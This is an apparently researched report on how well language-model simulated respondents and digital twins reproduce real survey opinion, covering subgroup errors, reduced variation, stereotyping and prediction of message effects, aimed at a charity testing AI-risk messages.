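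But some of the model's accuracy came from the real votes and surveys that Verasight had used to calibrate its personas. Fourteen races are also too few to measure the gap between simulation and polls precisely, especially since a national swing affects all of them at once. Verasight itself calls elections "arguably a best-case scenario for the method".

In *Polling Without People*, an academic team (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) simulated the 2026 House elections and missed in the other direction, estimating a Democratic lead of 18.7 points when the polling average was 8.7. They gave their personas invented biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news, then took them through stages modelled on how psychologists think people answer survey questions. Compared with personas that had only demographics, this moved the result towards the Democrats, as the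 polls suggested it should, but by too much. Personas who had to form a judgement from the news gave Democrats a larger lead than personas who saw no news, although this difference was very uncertain.

Polls can differ from election results, and the Senate polls leaned Republican, so the House simulation's error may have been less than 10 points. But it leaned too far left, while Verasight's simulation leaned too far right in the same election season. A charity therefore can't fix its toplines by assuming all language models are too liberal and subtracting a few points. The direction of the error seems to depend on both the model and how the simulated audience is built.

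### Who runs the tests

Many of these numbers come from companies with a financial interest in the results. Verasight sells surveys of real people and would lose business if simulated respondents worked well, so it has little reason to look for the best possible prompt. But university researchers such as Bisbee, Chen and Jonaitis and their colleagues have also found serious errors, and Verasight's Senate forecasts were close enough to the polls that the company doesn't seem to have sabotaged them.

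Companies that sell simulations have an interest in showing that they are accurate. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* reports an average error of 3.3 points for the company's digital twins on core topics such as shopping, sports and health, compared with 5 to 6 points for opt-in online panels, which anyone can join. But it also reports that only 19 of the company's 40-odd validation surveys, or 48%, had an error below 5 points. The 3.3-point average is therefore a poor guide to the twins' accuracy on subjects outside the core topics, such as AI risk. StatSocial also scored its twins against published figures from Pew, Gallup and others, which the twins may have recalled rather than predicted.

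StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* reports simulated vote shares for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris within 0.7 percentage points of the 2024 result. A language model trained after the election could get this close by repeating the result, though such accuracy would be remarkable in a simulation run beforehand.

Some companies have an interest on both sides. YouGov (2026), which built its business on polling real people, now markets digital twins as "fundamentally different – and better". Pew, which doesn't sell simulations, favors real respondents on principle. Deane writes that the center's primary commitment is to keep its work "people-centered", and Pew's guide to polling describes asking real people as a core philosophical point. Pew would therefore have a reason to reject simulated respondents even if they were perfectly accurate.

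AI bots that fill in human surveys can distort these comparisons. If bots have filled in part of a survey, a simulated audience may match it well because it's partly being compared with other language models. Pew Research Center calculates that a fraudster could earn $30,000 a month by having five AI bots fill in opt-in surveys all day, but that cheating with AI on Pew's own panel, which doesn't allow multiple accounts, would bring in about $22 a month. Pew has an interest in making this point, but the arithmetic is sound.

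The charity can avoid most of these problems by testing a vendor itself. For its Senate report, Verasight also simulated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey that was still unpublished. The charity could likewise ask a vendor for simulated toplines before the next big poll about AI comes out, and write down its own guesses the same day.

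## Which demographic groups do simulated respondents get wrong?

If the charity plans separate messages for Republicans, women or people on low incomes, it needs to know what each group thinks. Simulated answers are usually less accurate for groups than for the whole population. The overall result can be accurate even when the group results aren't, because errors in different groups can cancel out.

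In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had regulated AI too little. Suppose two simulations are meant to reproduce these answers for a population that is half Democratic and half Republican.

| | Real people | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 80% | 92% | 71% |
| Republicans | 58% | 46% | 67% |
| Topline | 69% | 69% | 69% |
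| Gap between parties | 22 points | 46 points | 4 points |

Both simulations match the topline exactly, but the first is off by 12 points for each party and doubles the gap between them, while the second is off by 9 points for each and nearly erases the gap. The errors cancel only for this mix of parties. In a state where 70% of people are Republicans, the true topline would be 64.6%, but the first simulation would give 59.8% and the second 68.2%.

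### Verasight's results by group

Verasight's first test shows the same pattern in real data. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) gave several OpenAI models the traits of 1,500 real survey participants, including their party. The best model was about 4 points off on Donald Trump's approval rating, but its average error across racial and age groups was 8 points. It predicted that 85% of Black respondents disapproved of Trump, when the real figure was 70%. It also got about a fifth of individuals wrong in each direction, counting some of Trump's opponents as supporters and some supporters as opponents, and many of these mistakes cancelled out.

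Verasight later reported an average subgroup error of 10 points in this study, with errors of up to 30 points for the smallest groups. Some of that error probably comes from the human survey. If the survey included about 180 Black adults, their disapproval figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. But the margin for a group of 50 people is 14 points, so some of the largest errors may partly reflect imprecise survey results.

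More information about each person didn't reliably help. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) switched to GPT-5 and also gave it people's voting records and opinions of Trump's tariffs. The results were still worse for subgroups than for the whole sample, and even the whole-sample result on immigration was 11.3 points off. The version that was most accurate on voting intentions for Congress was least accurate on Trump's approval, so a charity can't find the best set-up by testing on a single question.

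In January 2026, Verasight published a comparison of real and simulated answers to 52 questions on many subjects. The average error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. The simulation was most accurate when party largely determined the answer, as with restrictions on Black Lives Matter protests (2.5 points off). It was much less accurate when people in the same demographic group had different experiences, such as whether they had received poor medical care (30 points off). It was also 29 points off on whether workers who understand AI are less likely to lose their jobs. A persona prompt includes a person's age, party and occupation, but not whether their employer has just bought software that does half their work.

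Verasight's digital twin system, THESEUS, had an average error of 6.6 points for the whole population in June 2026. Morris and colleagues report larger errors for every party group, of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Adding simulated respondents hardly changed these errors. A poll of a dozen randomly chosen Republicans would typically be off by about 12 points on a yes-or-no question that divides their party evenly.

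### Republicans and rarer groups

A simulation that relies on party stereotypes should do badly for people who don't fit them. The draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested about 30 models on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. For all but one model, the typical error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats or independents. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had one of the lowest typical errors for the whole sample, 6.7 points, but its errors were 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans. Pew's digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

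Shor and colleagues also conclude that accuracy falls sharply for uncommon combinations, such as Black Republicans. They tested this only with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and the results are mixed. The model correctly predicted the majority position of Black Republicans on only 15 of the 30 issues, compared with 24 for all Republicans. But its average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans (26.9 points) than for all Republicans (29.5). Both results can be true if Black Republicans are more evenly divided, because a smaller error is then enough to get the majority position wrong. The survey also included only 121 Black Republicans. The model was bad at simulating Republicans in general, and there is less evidence that the rarity of the combination made it worse.

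In the same draft, Shor and colleagues test whether the order of the facts in a persona prompt matters. They described 200 people to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 100 different orders, without changing the facts or their wording. The gap between the highest and lowest topline was 6 points on the question about border patrols and 20 on one of the abortion questions. It exceeded 10 points on 13 of the 30 questions.

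These gaps are between the two most extreme results out of 100. The standard deviation was only about 2 points on most questions, so a single reordering would usually have a modest effect. Some of the variation may also come from the random draw of answers. Chen and colleagues separated the effects of prompt changes from this randomness in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.1% of its answers when they repeated an identical prompt and 9.8% when they reversed the order of the answer options. Rewriting the list of traits as a sentence changed about 9%. The charity should therefore use the same order for every message it compares, or it could mistake the effect of a reordered prompt for the effect of a message.

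### Group members and their imitators

The tests described so far compared percentages. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) looked instead at what people and models write in their own words. They asked whether a model that plays a member of a group sounds like the group's members or like outsiders imitating them.

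Researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some people answered as themselves. Others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. For example, a White participant might write as a Black person. In the summer of 2023, the researchers told four models, including GPT-4, to "speak from the perspective of" someone with each identity. They collected 100 answers per question from each source. One question asked what it is like to be, for example, a woman in American society today. Others asked about political issues, such as immigration, or whether a message was offensive.

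The researchers compared the answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each of the model's answers, they found the closest answer by a group member and the closest imitation by an outsider. If the imitations were closer on average, they said the model had *misportrayed* the group. They used five other measures to check that the result didn't depend on this method. One used the same lists of numbers but averaged over all pairs of answers, and the other four used shared words or a five-point rating of each answer.

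Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity for the question about life in America. The models were significantly closer to outsiders than to members of the group in 23 of the 24 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, they were closer to outsiders in 26 of 48 comparisons for women and 27 of 48 for Generation Z. The effect almost disappeared on the questions about offensive messages. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the faces of people at the border, though a real person with poor eyesight might well have talked about wages instead.

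Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to how people mention identity online. People seldom state their own race or gender, so when a text names a group, an outsider may well have written it. For instance, White Americans rarely mention that they are White, but other people do. This would also explain why the results differ between groups.

The second problem is *flattening*, in which a model's answers vary less than those of the group's real members. Wang and colleagues found it in all four models on nearly every measure. When they sorted 100 answers into five categories, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. They attribute flattening to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which discourages unusual answers.

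They tried three remedies:

- Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought answers closer to those of real Black men and women, though not all the way. It helped less for White people.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't restore human variety. GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its opinions became as diverse as people's.
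- Describing personas by their hobbies, politics or even star signs produced at least as wide a range of answers as describing them by race or gender. This is useful for brainstorming, but it doesn't tell the charity what any demographic group thinks.

Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have both problems if developers train them in the same way. But the four models they studied are now old, and the study didn't include conservatives or people on low incomes as groups.

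### Exaggerated and compressed differences

Flattening, the loss of variety within a group, can increase the differences between groups. Suppose 60% of women and 45% of men are worried about AI. If a model gives every persona the most common answer in its group, all the simulated women will be worried and none of the simulated men will be, so the gap will grow from 15 points to 100. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found a milder version of this in GPT-4 and Llama models. Even when the models matched a group's majority opinion, they often gave it much more frequently than real members did.

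*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only a voter's gender, gave the same answer all 20 times, assigning one gender entirely to the Democrats and the other to the Republicans. With race, age, education, ideology and interest in politics added for 5,141 real voters from 2020, the model predicted 85% of votes correctly and was only 3.1 points off overall. But it still predicted a gender gap of about 20 points, when the real gap was between five and six. It made men too Republican by 10.6 points, women too Democratic by 3.5, and voters with no more than a high school education too Republican by 10.8.

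By contrast, Claude reproduced the differences between racial groups almost correctly when given the full profile, and its result for Black voters was within a point of the correct figure. Its largest error for a racial group was 13.5 points, for Native Americans, but the data included only 89 of them. Qi and colleagues found similar patterns for gender and education in the 2012 and 2016 elections, and in a small Llama model.

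Chen and colleagues measured exaggeration by how much of the variation in answers a trait explains. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. But the study had only about 100 simulated respondents per question. When these are split into seven political groups, chance differences between such small groups would make politics seem to explain about 6% of the variation even if it explained none. That could account for much of the typical exaggeration on American questions (3 to 10 percentage points), but not for the 67%.

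The THESEUS twins did the opposite with parties. Morris and colleagues found that the system pulled each party towards an even split, so Republicans didn't lean far enough right and Democrats didn't lean far enough left. They call it paradoxical that this didn't happen to Black people, young people or graduates, who also lean strongly to one side.

| | Political facts in the persona | Answer format | Differences between groups |
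|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | The person's real party and ideology | One answer | Black respondents too opposed to Trump |
| Qi and colleagues | The person's real ideology, but no party | One vote | Gender and education exaggerated, race about right |
| Chen and colleagues (US questions) | The person's real party and political views | One answer or probabilities | Mostly exaggerated |
| Morris and colleagues (THESEUS) | Party, ideology and past vote estimated from other traits | Probabilities | Parties compressed, but not race, age or education |

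The answer format probably doesn't explain why THESEUS got different results from the other studies. THESEUS used probabilities and most of the others used single answers, but Chen and colleagues tried both formats and found exaggeration with each. When Qi and colleagues averaged five runs per voter instead of taking the majority answer, no group's result changed by more than about 1.5 points, because the model usually made the same mistake every time.

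The way Verasight built its personas is a more likely cause. It started with Census records, which don't include politics, and used separate statistical models to estimate each person's party, ideology and 2024 vote from demographics and location. Suppose half of the people with a certain profile are Republicans and half voted for Trump. In reality, these are mostly the same people. But if a program draws the two traits separately, only half of its Republicans will have voted for Trump. A language model given a Republican persona who voted for Kamala Harris will reasonably give a moderate answer.

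This explanation would also resolve the paradox. Race, age and education came from the Census records, and the estimates of politics took them into account, so Black personas would lean Democratic to about the right degree. Verasight attributes just over half of the system's overall error to the estimated traits. It could test the explanation by running THESEUS with real people's actual party, ideology and vote. If the gap between the parties then widened, the language model would not be the cause of the compression.

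Shared information can also make simulated people too similar. When Verasight gave every persona the same summary of current news, it worked like an instruction and their answers converged. A charity might cause the same problem by adding a page of background on AI to every prompt, so that personas who are supposed to know nothing about AI answer as if they had read it.

Simulated respondents therefore tend to exaggerate differences between groups when they are given real people's traits, but can understate them when the traits are mismatched or every respondent gets the same briefing. There are exceptions, such as race in Qi and colleagues' study, so a charity can't correct the error without knowing the real answers to at least some of its questions.

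### Messages for conservatives, women and low-income audiences

Campaigns often use group results to choose an audience, such as the group least worried about AI. Chen and colleagues tested this use by asking which group was highest on each attitude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group in half of the American cases. Random choice would have done worse, since many of the comparisons involved more than two groups, but the model's picks are still a poor basis for spending a campaign budget. In the international data, the model also produced a 74-point gap between education levels on whether government should provide for everyone, when the real gap was under 5 points.

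Democrats and Republicans differ over AI regulation but have similar expectations of harm. The main danger in simulating conservatives is that a model relying on party stereotypes could make Republicans seem unconcerned about AI, and the charity might then spend its money persuading them of a risk they already recognise. Simulated conservatives may also respond too favourably to messages. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested reworded news on Republicans, then simulated 176 of them, matching their demographics and attitudes. The simulation overestimated how well the rewording worked.

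The charity could leave gender out of the persona prompt but record it separately, so that it can still compare women with men. When Qi and colleagues did this, the larger of the two gender errors fell from 10.7 to 6.2 points, with almost no loss of accuracy for individuals. Leaving out education reduced the largest education error from 10.9 to 3.9 points. But leaving out race made Claude's result for Black voters 18.5 points too Republican. Leaving out gender would also be a bad idea when testing a message about fake sexual images of women, because gender may strongly affect reactions to it.

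Telling the model to be fair can increase its error. When Qi and colleagues added an instruction not to under-represent the voting preferences of a person's racial or ethnic community, Claude's error for Native Americans rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, apparently because the instruction made it rely even more on race.

There is less evidence about low-income audiences, because these studies mostly report results by education rather than income. In all three elections that Qi and colleagues simulated, both models overstated Republican support among people with no more than a high school education, by 5 to 16 points. Researchers at Columbia University also found that simulations were more accurate for educated, richer and politically moderate people. A message about AI and jobs might be aimed at warehouse workers and cleaners, who often don't fit any of those descriptions. Their answers may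 also depend on details that a typical persona prompt leaves out, such as whether their employer has started to use AI or how long they could manage without a wage.

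## Do simulated respondents differ from one another as much as people do?

Simulated respondents usually agree with one another more than real people do, even when their average answer is right. The charity could therefore conclude that most people are mildly worried when in fact some are very worried and others are not worried at all.

Researchers compare spread by dividing the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers. A ratio below 1 means that the simulated answers are under-dispersed, or vary less than the human ones. If the human standard deviation is 25 points and the simulated one is 15, the ratio is 0.6. A charity that used the simulated figure to plan its message test would recruit about 390 people per group instead of 1,090, and would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a 3-point effect.

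*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) calculated this ratio for attitudes to AI. The study used data from up to 12,583 people aged 18 to 65 in a 2024 Eurobarometer survey of all 27 EU countries. Four language models received each person's profile, including job, politics and trust in institutions, and answered 18 questions about AI. The researchers combined the answers into three scales from 1 to 4.

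| Ratio of standard deviations | General views of AI | Effects of AI at work | Specific workplace uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.33 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

A simulation can vary about as much as people do and still be inaccurate. Grok's answers about the effects of AI at work varied almost as much as people's, but their average was 0.42 points too negative, or 14% of the scale. Of the four language models, Claude had the smallest errors for individuals, but its answers varied the least on every scale.

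### Predicting people and resembling them

Claude's combination of small errors and narrow spread makes sense. Suppose two people have identical profiles, but one rates their worry at 30 and the other at 80. A model given only the profile can't tell them apart. If it predicts 55 for both, it is wrong by 25 points each time. If it predicts 80 for both, it is right for one person and wrong by 50 points for the other, which scores worse because the usual measure squares the errors. The best prediction is therefore the same for both people, even though their answers differ. The random forest in the table, a standard prediction method that D'Ecclesiis and colleagues trained on real answers, predicted individuals better than any of the language models did, and its predictions had only about half the human spread.

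Simulated answers can also have the right distribution but be wrong about individuals. If you randomly shuffled real answers among the people who gave them, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the distribution would be perfect, but you would know nothing about any individual. A charity needs the right distribution to learn how divided the public is, and it also needs the right answer for each person if it wants to learn which people are worried.

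Variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, makes it possible to separate two sources of disagreement:

total variance = variance between profiles + variance within profiles

People's answers vary because different kinds of people give different answers on average (variance between profiles) and because people of the same kind disagree (variance within profiles). Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, estimated both variances for 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, which covers 28 countries. They gave two models 31 facts about each person, including 21 personal values, and asked 15 questions about politics, trust, religion and other subjects. The table shows the results as a share of the total human variance.

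| | Explained by the profile | Not explained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 19.2% | 80.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 25.5% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.8% | 14.7% | 61.5% |

Gemini's simulated respondents differed from one another about as much overall as people did, but those with different profiles disagreed far too much and those with similar profiles disagreed far too little.

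The missing variance includes the effects of everything in people's lives that the 31 facts leave out. It also includes passing moods and careless answers, which are less important to reproduce. Asking the model the same question again doesn't restore the missing variance. When Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini each question three times for 1,000 of the profiles, the variation between runs was only 12% of the unexplained human variance.

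The models also relied heavily on whichever fact about the person was closest in meaning to the question. How much a person cares about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change, compared with 25% in people's answers. If the charity wrote "distrusts new technology" into a persona prompt, it might learn little more than that from the answers about AI.

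### Digital twins at Columbia

Digital twins ought to reduce this problem because they start from far more information about each person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public test. In it, 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset took part in 19 new preregistered studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news story. Each person's twin was a copy of GPT-4.1 given that person's 500-odd earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text. The twin then answered the same new questions as the person.

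The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues also compared each twin with the person it simulated and repeated the test with less information in the prompt.

| | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
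| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. This measure favors cautious answers near the middle of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly along the scale, a program that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75.

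People don't reproduce their own answers perfectly either. In an earlier test on the same dataset, digital twins had an accuracy of 0.72, which was 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered the same questions twice, so people scored about 0.82. This is only a rough ceiling for the new studies because they used different questions. But a model with no personal information covers more than half the distance from random answers to that ceiling, and adding 500 answers about the person raises accuracy by only 0.014.

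The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins who did the same. It is about 0.2, so the twins' answers account for roughly 4% of the variation between people. The earlier answers improve the correlation more than they improve accuracy, and Peng and colleagues explain why with an example. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographics answer 3 for both. Twins with full histories answer 3 and 5, so the people are in the right order, but each answer is still one point off.

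The researchers describe five distortions:

- *Insufficient individuation* is their name for twins that stay too close to the underlying model. On average, a twin's answer was 25% of the scale away from its own human's answer, but only 17.5% away from the answer of a model that knew nothing about the person.
- *Stereotyping* means relying on demographics. The twins were closer still, at 13%, to versions that had only the 14 demographic facts.
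- *Representation bias* means that accuracy differs between groups, as it did by education, income and politics.
- *Ideological biases* pushed answers in a consistent direction. Twins trusted other people more than their humans did, and were more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- *Hyper-rationality* made twins too knowledgeable. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, including questions about marketplace fees that many of their humans got wrong.

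The correlation is low partly because even 500 answers evidently reveal little about how someone will answer an unrelated question. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional prediction program on the same personal histories, together with up to 650 people's answers to the new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins were given none of the new answers, yet did about as well on this measure as the program did after training on 180 people. A better model may therefore not help much, and neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro significantly outperformed GPT-4.1.

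### A narrow margin around the wrong number

The twins' average answers differed from the human averages by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations across all outcomes. An error of that size would be nearly 9 points on the charity's worry scale, which has a standard deviation of 25 points.

Suppose the charity simulates 5,000 people and calculates a margin of error in the usual way. If their answers varied as much as real ones, the margin would be 0.7 points. With a ratio of 0.6, it would be 0.4. The charity might then report that average worry is 64, plus or minus 0.4, when the true figure is 55. Under-dispersion makes this false precision worse because the margin shrinks as the simulated answers become more alike.

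Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' averages were about as accurate as those from a random sample of ten people. This overstates the twins' accuracy because it treats their average error as a root-mean-square error, which is normally larger. Using the average error for both the twins and the random sample gives a sample of about five people.

Even if the error cancelled out in a comparison of two messages, the margin of error would still be misleading. It is calculated as if 5,000 answers from one model were 5,000 independent opinions. Any mistake the model makes about a message will appear in thousands of those answers and look like a reliable finding.

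### Realistic answers from unrealistic people

A simulation can match the public's answers to each question and still combine those answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose half the public is worried about AI and wants it regulated, while the other half is neither worried nor in favour of regulation. A simulation could get both percentages right but assign the two answers independently. A quarter of its respondents would then be worried but not in favour of regulation, and another quarter would be in favour but not worried. This would mislead a charity looking for worried people to win over to regulation, because in reality everyone who is worried already supports it.

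*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) proposes two measures that compare respondents across all their answers instead of one question at a time. The study used 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey and the ANES. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers.

The *respondent coverage gap* measures how well the simulation represents real people. For each real person, the researchers find the most similar simulated respondent and record the distance between them. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which only 5% of people exceed, so the measure focuses on people whom the simulation represents badly. Finally, they divide this by the 95th percentile of the distances between each real person and the most similar other real person. A result of 1 means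 the simulation covers the population as well as a second human sample would, and higher values mean worse coverage.

The *off-support ratio* reverses the comparison by matching each simulated respondent to the most similar real person. A value above 1 means that some simulated respondents are unlike anyone in the survey. A value below 1 with a high coverage gap means that the simulated respondents cluster around typical people and leave others out.

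| Respondent coverage gap | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, with percentages corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Answers drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Answers drawn with realistic links between pairs | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The third row shows a simple program that draws each answer at random from the real percentages, so its respondents have no consistent outlook. It still covered the population better than any of the uncorrected language models. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the program had the real answers and the models didn't. The second row is more informative, because the models there were given the correct percentages for every question and still fell short of a human sample.

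The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Gemini Flash-Lite produced respondents who clustered around typical people in both surveys. On the ANES, the other three models produced some respondents who were unlike any real person. Generating more respondents reduced the coverage gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real people, the gap on the World Values Survey was still between 1.09 and 1.13 for the three models tested at that size.

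Most of these models were small or inexpensive, and Kumagae and Kaneko kept reasoning (the text a model generates before it answers) to a minimum. Larger models and more reasoning narrowed the gap in most cases, as did showing the model all of a respondent's earlier answers instead of up to three. But no setting did better than the program in the last row.

Suchecki and Florès found a similar loss of variety. They estimated how many independent patterns of disagreement the answers to their 15 questions contained, and found nearly ten among real people and about five among simulated ones. A simulated audience for AI messages may likewise consist mostly of people who fear everything about AI and people who fear nothing about it, with too few who fear losing their job but dismiss the risk of extinction.

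### Turning free text into ratings

Simulated answers might vary too little because of the way researchers ask for them. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, using 57 Colgate-Palmolive product surveys. When they asked GPT-4o for a number from 1 to 5, it usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5. Real people mostly answered 4 or 5.

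Their alternative, semantic similarity rating, lets the simulated consumer reply in words, such as "I'd probably buy it." A second program turns the reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each rating, and calculates how similar the reply is to each. If the similarities to the statements for 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65, the method subtracts the lowest, which leaves 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, and scales these to add up to 100%. The reply then counts as 10% "2", 20% "3", 40% "4" and 30% "5". Maier and colleagues averaged the results over six sets of reference statements.

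With GPT-4o, the largest gap between the real and simulated cumulative distributions fell from an average of 74 percentage points to 12. This is a big improvement, but the method can produce a realistic distribution without any disagreement between respondents. If every simulated consumer wrote exactly the same sentence, it would still produce 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%.

One of the study's experiments supports this. When the researchers removed all demographic information from the prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the distribution was more realistic than with personas, and the gap was only 9 points. But the model became much worse at distinguishing popular products from unpopular ones.

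The method's best-known result, "90% of human test-retest reliability", is about ranking products. Maier and colleagues correlated the average real ratings of 57 products with the average simulated ratings and got 0.72. Two groups of real people wouldn't agree perfectly either, especially since most of the products scored close to 4. To estimate the highest correlation to expect, the researchers repeatedly split each survey's participants in half and correlated the two halves' averages. The simulation reached 90% of that maximum. Asking the model directly for a number reached about 80%, even though so many of its answers were 3, so a good ranking doesn't show that the spread of answers is realistic.

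Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they warn that the statements may work less well elsewhere. With new statements for a question about how relevant each product was, the simulation reached 82% of the ceiling. The researchers also attribute their success partly to the many online discussions of such products. The charity would have to write its own statements for worry about AI and check them against human answers.

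### The indifferent, the hostile and the undecided

Simulated audiences underrepresent people with extreme views, who are often the people a campaign most needs to hear from. *Plausible but Not Valid*, a 2026 audit of language models as survey respondents, found that models chose the ends of a scale 22 percentage points less often than people and the midpoint 17 points more often. On a question about AI risk, the people at the ends would include those who are terrified and those who think the subject is nonsense.

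Simulated samples can leave out almost everyone who is indifferent. In Suchecki and Florès' survey data, 20.1% of people said they were "not at all interested" in politics, compared with 0.1% of simulated respondents. Between 80% and 89% of the simulated respondents, depending on the model, were "quite interested", compared with a third of the people. Something similar could easily happen with AI, since 19% of the Americans in Rethink Priorities' survey weren't worried about it at all. A charity could then refine a message for people who are already paying attention, without learning that a fifth of the public would ignore it.

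A simulation that misses hostile reactions can make a message look better than it is. Suppose a warning raises worry by 20 points among 20% of readers and lowers it by 20 points among another 5%, who find it hysterical. The average effect is 3 points. A simulation that showed no change in the hostile readers would give an average of 4 points, which is a small error, but it would hide the backlash.

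Studies often rule out "don't know" before the model answers. Suchecki and Florès told their models to select one of the listed options, and the example they give doesn't include "don't know". Peng and colleagues repeated a request whenever a twin left a question blank or gave an answer outside the scale. These are sensible ways to get complete data, but they require every simulated respondent to give an opinion. The charity could offer "don't know" as an option, though the best model in Verasight's first test hardly ever chose it.

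A small sample of real people would reveal much of this variation. If 19% of the public isn't worried at all, a random sample of 20 people will include at least one such person more than 98% of the time. If the charity's model simulated worry about AI the way the models in the European study simulated interest in politics, a simulated audience of 1,000 would include about one person who isn't worried at all.

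## Can models predict which message will persuade people?

A language model can correctly predict which message would worry people more even if it misjudges how worried they are. Predicting which message works better is also the use of simulated audiences with the best evidence. GPT-4's predictions closely followed the results of 70 real experiments, although it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. It is less clear how well a model can choose among twenty messages on the same subject, which is what the charity needs.

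### When errors cancel

A simulated message test subtracts one simulated average from another, so:

estimated effect = true effect + bias with the message − bias without it

The biases cancel if they are equal, as they were for Model A in the first section. Comparing two messages is even easier because it doesn't require the control group. A model could exaggerate the effect of every message by 3 points, or double every effect, and still rank the messages correctly. The ranking will be wrong only if the model misjudges some messages more than others.

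This can happen when simulated support for a rule is already near 100%, because no message can raise it much. It can also happen when the simulated audience leaves out the people a message works on. Suppose message 1 raises worry by 10 points, but only among the 20% of people who are indifferent to AI, while message 2 raises everyone else's worry by 1 point. Message 1 has the larger average effect, 2 points against 0.8. In a simulated audience with no indifferent people, message 1 has no effect and message 2 appears more persuasive.

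Models also process every word of a message, whereas many people skim. A long message with its best point in the last paragraph would presumably do better in a simulation than with human readers.

### Seventy experiments

The main evidence comes from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments, each with a nationally representative sample of Americans. The experiments had 119,330 participants in total and measured 469 effects. The researchers gave GPT-4 the texts and questions from each experiment, described hypothetical respondents, and asked how such people would respond. They calculated the predicted effects by comparing the simulated answers across conditions, as the charity would.

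An earlier working paper by the same team, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects, based on 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The predictions therefore account for about 72% of the variation in the real effects. The published paper also reports a strong correlation, and finds that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people.

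GPT-4 might have been reproducing results from its training data, so Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analyzed experiments that nobody had published or posted online before its training cut-off. The correlation remained high, and it was also high for predictions from well-known open-weight models, which anyone can download.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer work supports the same conclusion. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, mentions an October 2026 study by the economist Eva Vivalt, which found that language models predicted the results of randomised trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. The trials came from the American Economic Association's registry, where researchers record their plans in advance. Some of the results may have circulated as drafts before publication. Even so, Recht's judgement that language models are excellent at prediction carries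 some weight, because he doubts that they can measure public opinion and is otherwise baffled that anyone takes simulated respondents seriously.

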